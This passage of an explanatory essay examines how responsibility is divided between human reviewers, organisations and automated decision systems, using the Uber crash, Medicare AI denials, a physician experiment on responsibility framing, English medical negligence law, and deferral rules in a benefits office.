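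The fatal crash of a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. According to the official investigation, cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which left almost no time to react. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

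The late warning doesn't fully excuse the driver, who was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alarm but had been looking down for several seconds. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had nothing to do but watch for 19 minutes and then had to react instantly. Both were at fault, because the driver broke the rule and Uber relied on a rule that few people could follow for long.

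Office staff can be in a similar position. Htin notes that social workers get blamed for ignoring the data if they override a system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow a system that discriminates. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) adds that deadlines and productivity targets can make it rational to accept the system's output. A case worker with 18 minutes per claim may be allowed to override the system but not have time to work out when they should.

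### Someone to question

The best reason for an office to keep its reviewers is that a claimant can question a named person who has the power to refuse what the system proposes, even if reviewers often miss errors and then take the blame unfairly.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful back condition, had part of a planned treatment denied three times under Medicare's AI trial. On the third denial, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision and responded, "It's not even another person at the other end?" (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*).

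A person at the other end could have listened to the doctors, explained the denial and reversed it, or refused to issue it if they thought it was wrong. They wouldn't need to be more accurate than the system on average to do any of this. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

The argument for having a person answer for a decision fails if that person can only read out the system's answer, and it does not justify making one person answer for everything. A case worker can explain why they refused a claim, but not why the office never tested the mobility score or why it allowed only 18 minutes. An office should therefore record the names of both the case worker who made each refusal and a senior official responsible for the rule and the staffing. Claimants, or a body acting for them, could then question both.

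### What the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify the several forms of the power to refuse using computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They treat the person as a source that the program consults and count the program's "real queries", meaning questions whose answers can change the possible results. The last column below applies their scheme to the benefits office.

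| Arrangement | Real queries | With a route planner | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The case worker lets a refusal go out or blocks it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes | The case worker sees the score and decides the claim |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The driver and the planner work out the trip together | The case worker settles disputed facts, and the system recalculates each time |

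Human control over a decision can be weaker in practice than on paper. Lenders who used SCHUFA's credit scores could formally make their own decisions, an arrangement classed as endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues argue that because lenders relied so heavily on the scores, the court in effect treated the arrangement as trivial monitoring.

They favour involved interaction, partly because each question gives some insight into how the program reaches its result. But they claim that this creates an "unavoidable" trade-off. More exchanges make the decision easier to explain, but they also make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. If a person makes a single decision at the end, responsibility is easier to assign, but the program's reasoning stays hidden.

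The trade-off is plausible, but they argue for it informally, without proving it. Their mathematics classifies arrangements and does not measure responsibility. Good records can also reduce the problem. Suppose a case worker answers six questions and the system then refuses the claim. The office can rerun the claim, changing one answer each time. If only a different answer about night-time care turns the refusal into an award, that answer was decisive. But if two wrong answers were each enough to cause the refusal, the claim will still be refused when either one is corrected alone, and it remains unclear who or what was at fault.

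Responsibility can be assigned to the wrong person even when it seems easy to assign. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, where the person's contribution should be easy to identify, yet they also use the case as their main example of a human scapegoat.

Courts don't always need proof of the exact cause to assign liability. In British cases, workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer had caused the disease, so the courts made each pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. Courts might similarly divide liability between an office and its software supplier instead of leaving it with the case worker.

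### An experiment on assigning responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes how well they use AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise a diagnosis if it differed from the advice.

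One group read that physicians were fully responsible for the result, and another read that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. In a third, "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of these messages.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
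|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group's 12.5-point advantage over the control group was statistically significant. The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well. The four groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, and the equal and dynamic groups then changed theirs at similar rates, so the dynamic group seems to have been better at judging when to change.

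These results need to be replicated before an office relies on them. The groups were small, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. The dynamic group's reminders came at the moment of disagreement, so a simple prompt to check again might have worked as well. The dynamic group's confidence score also looks implausibly good. If Liu and Wu calculated it case by case, as their definition suggests, physicians who got 28% of cases wrong must have had almost no confidence in those answers. Liu and Wu add that people might ignore the reminders over time.

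Holding physicians fully responsible did not make them more accurate. Albright's Kentucky findings suggest that the consequences of mistakes affect how lenient judges are, but becoming more lenient or more cautious doesn't necessarily improve their judgement.

### Negligence when clinicians follow or reject AI

The physicians in the experiment read statements about responsibility, but in real cases courts decide who is liable. Under the Bolam test, an English court does not find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion must be logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these tests to diagnostic tools that outperform doctors on average.

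Rejecting such a tool's advice isn't automatically negligent. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases and the average doctor in 85%, but a particular specialist is right in 93%. The tool's advantage over the average doctor is then no reason to doubt this specialist's judgement. The patient may also belong to a group on which nobody has validated the tool.

Berz argues that doctors should have to justify rejecting a tool's advice only if using the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the NHS, must also have endorsed it, and the doctor must be able to understand the recommendation in clinical terms. The doctor could then justify rejecting the advice by showing that the tool was not designed for the patient's case or that there was evidence of bias, but not by citing general unease about AI.

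Following an endorsed tool normally counts as reasonable practice, but a doctor can still be negligent. Suppose a tool misses a brain tumour, and the doctor orders no further tests even though the patient's symptoms suggest a tumour. The doctor could be liable for ignoring the symptoms, using the tool outside its intended purpose or disregarding a known weakness in it.

The requirement that doctors understand each recommendation is debatable, since they prescribe drugs based on trials without knowing every detail of how the drugs work. Berz replies that approval of an AI tool currently provides less assurance than approval of a drug. If testing improved, the case for requiring an explanation would weaken, especially since Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice.

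A patient must also prove that the error probably caused harm. If a doctor carelessly rejects a correct tumour warning but earlier treatment would have made no difference, a claim for the patient's death will normally fail.

There will be little precedent for the first NHS claims over AI. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, warned that doctors and the NHS could face claims over AI errors unless liability rules change (eWeek, *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, 2026). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says in its guidance on AI that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI-assisted treatment. It expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the developer, and tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision.

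The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law, has published a statement on liability for AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an NHS trust must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians adequately. The trust is also liable if an employee uses AI negligently, though it may recover money from the developer. A patient can therefore claim against the trust whether the fault lay in the rule, the staffing or one doctor's carelessness. Someone refused a welfare benefit would usually appeal rather than sue for negligence.

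Missing records can count against the organisation. Berz cites Keefe, where an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. A court might treat a hospital similarly if it deleted an AI tool's output that it had a duty to keep. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions they were using and when.

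A doctor who broke a hospital's deferral rule would probably have to explain why. Proof that colleagues also broke it could help under the Bolam test, but only if responsible doctors would defend the practice on medical grounds. A shortcut that everyone takes because the clinic is busy might not meet that condition.

### What inconsistent application does to accountability

When staff follow a deferral rule only some of the time, they treat like cases differently. Suppose two claimants have identical files in the doubtful group. One gets a review and an award, while the other's case worker skips the review and lets the system's refusal stand. The office can't use the rule to justify the difference, because the rule required a review for both.

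A departure from the rule may be justified if the cases only looked alike. For example, a case worker might phone one claimant and learn that their condition has worsened since the medical report. The case worker should record that fact at the time, and the office should be willing to treat the next claimant in that situation the same way.

Published error rates are also misleading when staff follow the rule inconsistently. Suppose the office tested its rule on 200 doubtful claims and published an error rate of 12% (24 mistakes). In the earlier example, case workers skipped 50 of 200 required reviews, which added nine mistakes. The actual error rate would then be 33 in 200, or 16.5%. An elected body that approved the rule based on its tests, as Green proposes, would have approved a procedure that the office doesn't consistently follow.

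Skipping reviews could also reduce errors. If case workers skip only claims they can tell are simple, the system might make two mistakes in those 50. If reviewers still err in 12% of the other 150, they would make 18 mistakes, bringing the total to 20 and the error rate to 10%. The published figure would still be wrong. The office should then test the staff's version of the rule and, if the test confirms the lower error rate, adopt it and publish the new figure.

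When many people break the rule, the office can also choose whom to blame. Suppose 20 case workers each skip a quarter of their required reviews, and one of the skipped claims ends in an eviction and a newspaper story. The office disciplines the case worker who skipped that review, but not the other 19, who broke the same rule and were luckier.

The office might reply that the colleagues were justified in breaking the rule and this case worker wasn't. Perhaps the colleagues skipped reviews only when a recent report already settled the question, while this case worker skipped them at random. That would be a fair reason to treat the case worker differently. To establish it, the office would have to compare the case worker's decisions with those of careful colleagues, not just prove that the case worker broke a rule everyone breaks.

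An organisation can use a deferral rule in its own defence. It can tell a claimant or a court that its policy requires a person to review every doubtful claim, and present a skipped review as one employee's failure. If managers knew that staff skipped a quarter of the reviews, the rule can create a moral crumple zone, in which staff take the blame for a practice their managers tolerated.

An office may still be entitled to rely on a rule that staff don't always follow, because if they depart from it for good reasons, perfect adherence would make decisions worse. But the office should have to produce the rule along with its record of departures, the reasons for them and how managers responded. If managers knew that a particular kind of departure was usually right and left the rule unchanged, they should answer for that too, because they relied on staff to correct the rule's errors while leaving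 staff open to blame for breaking it.
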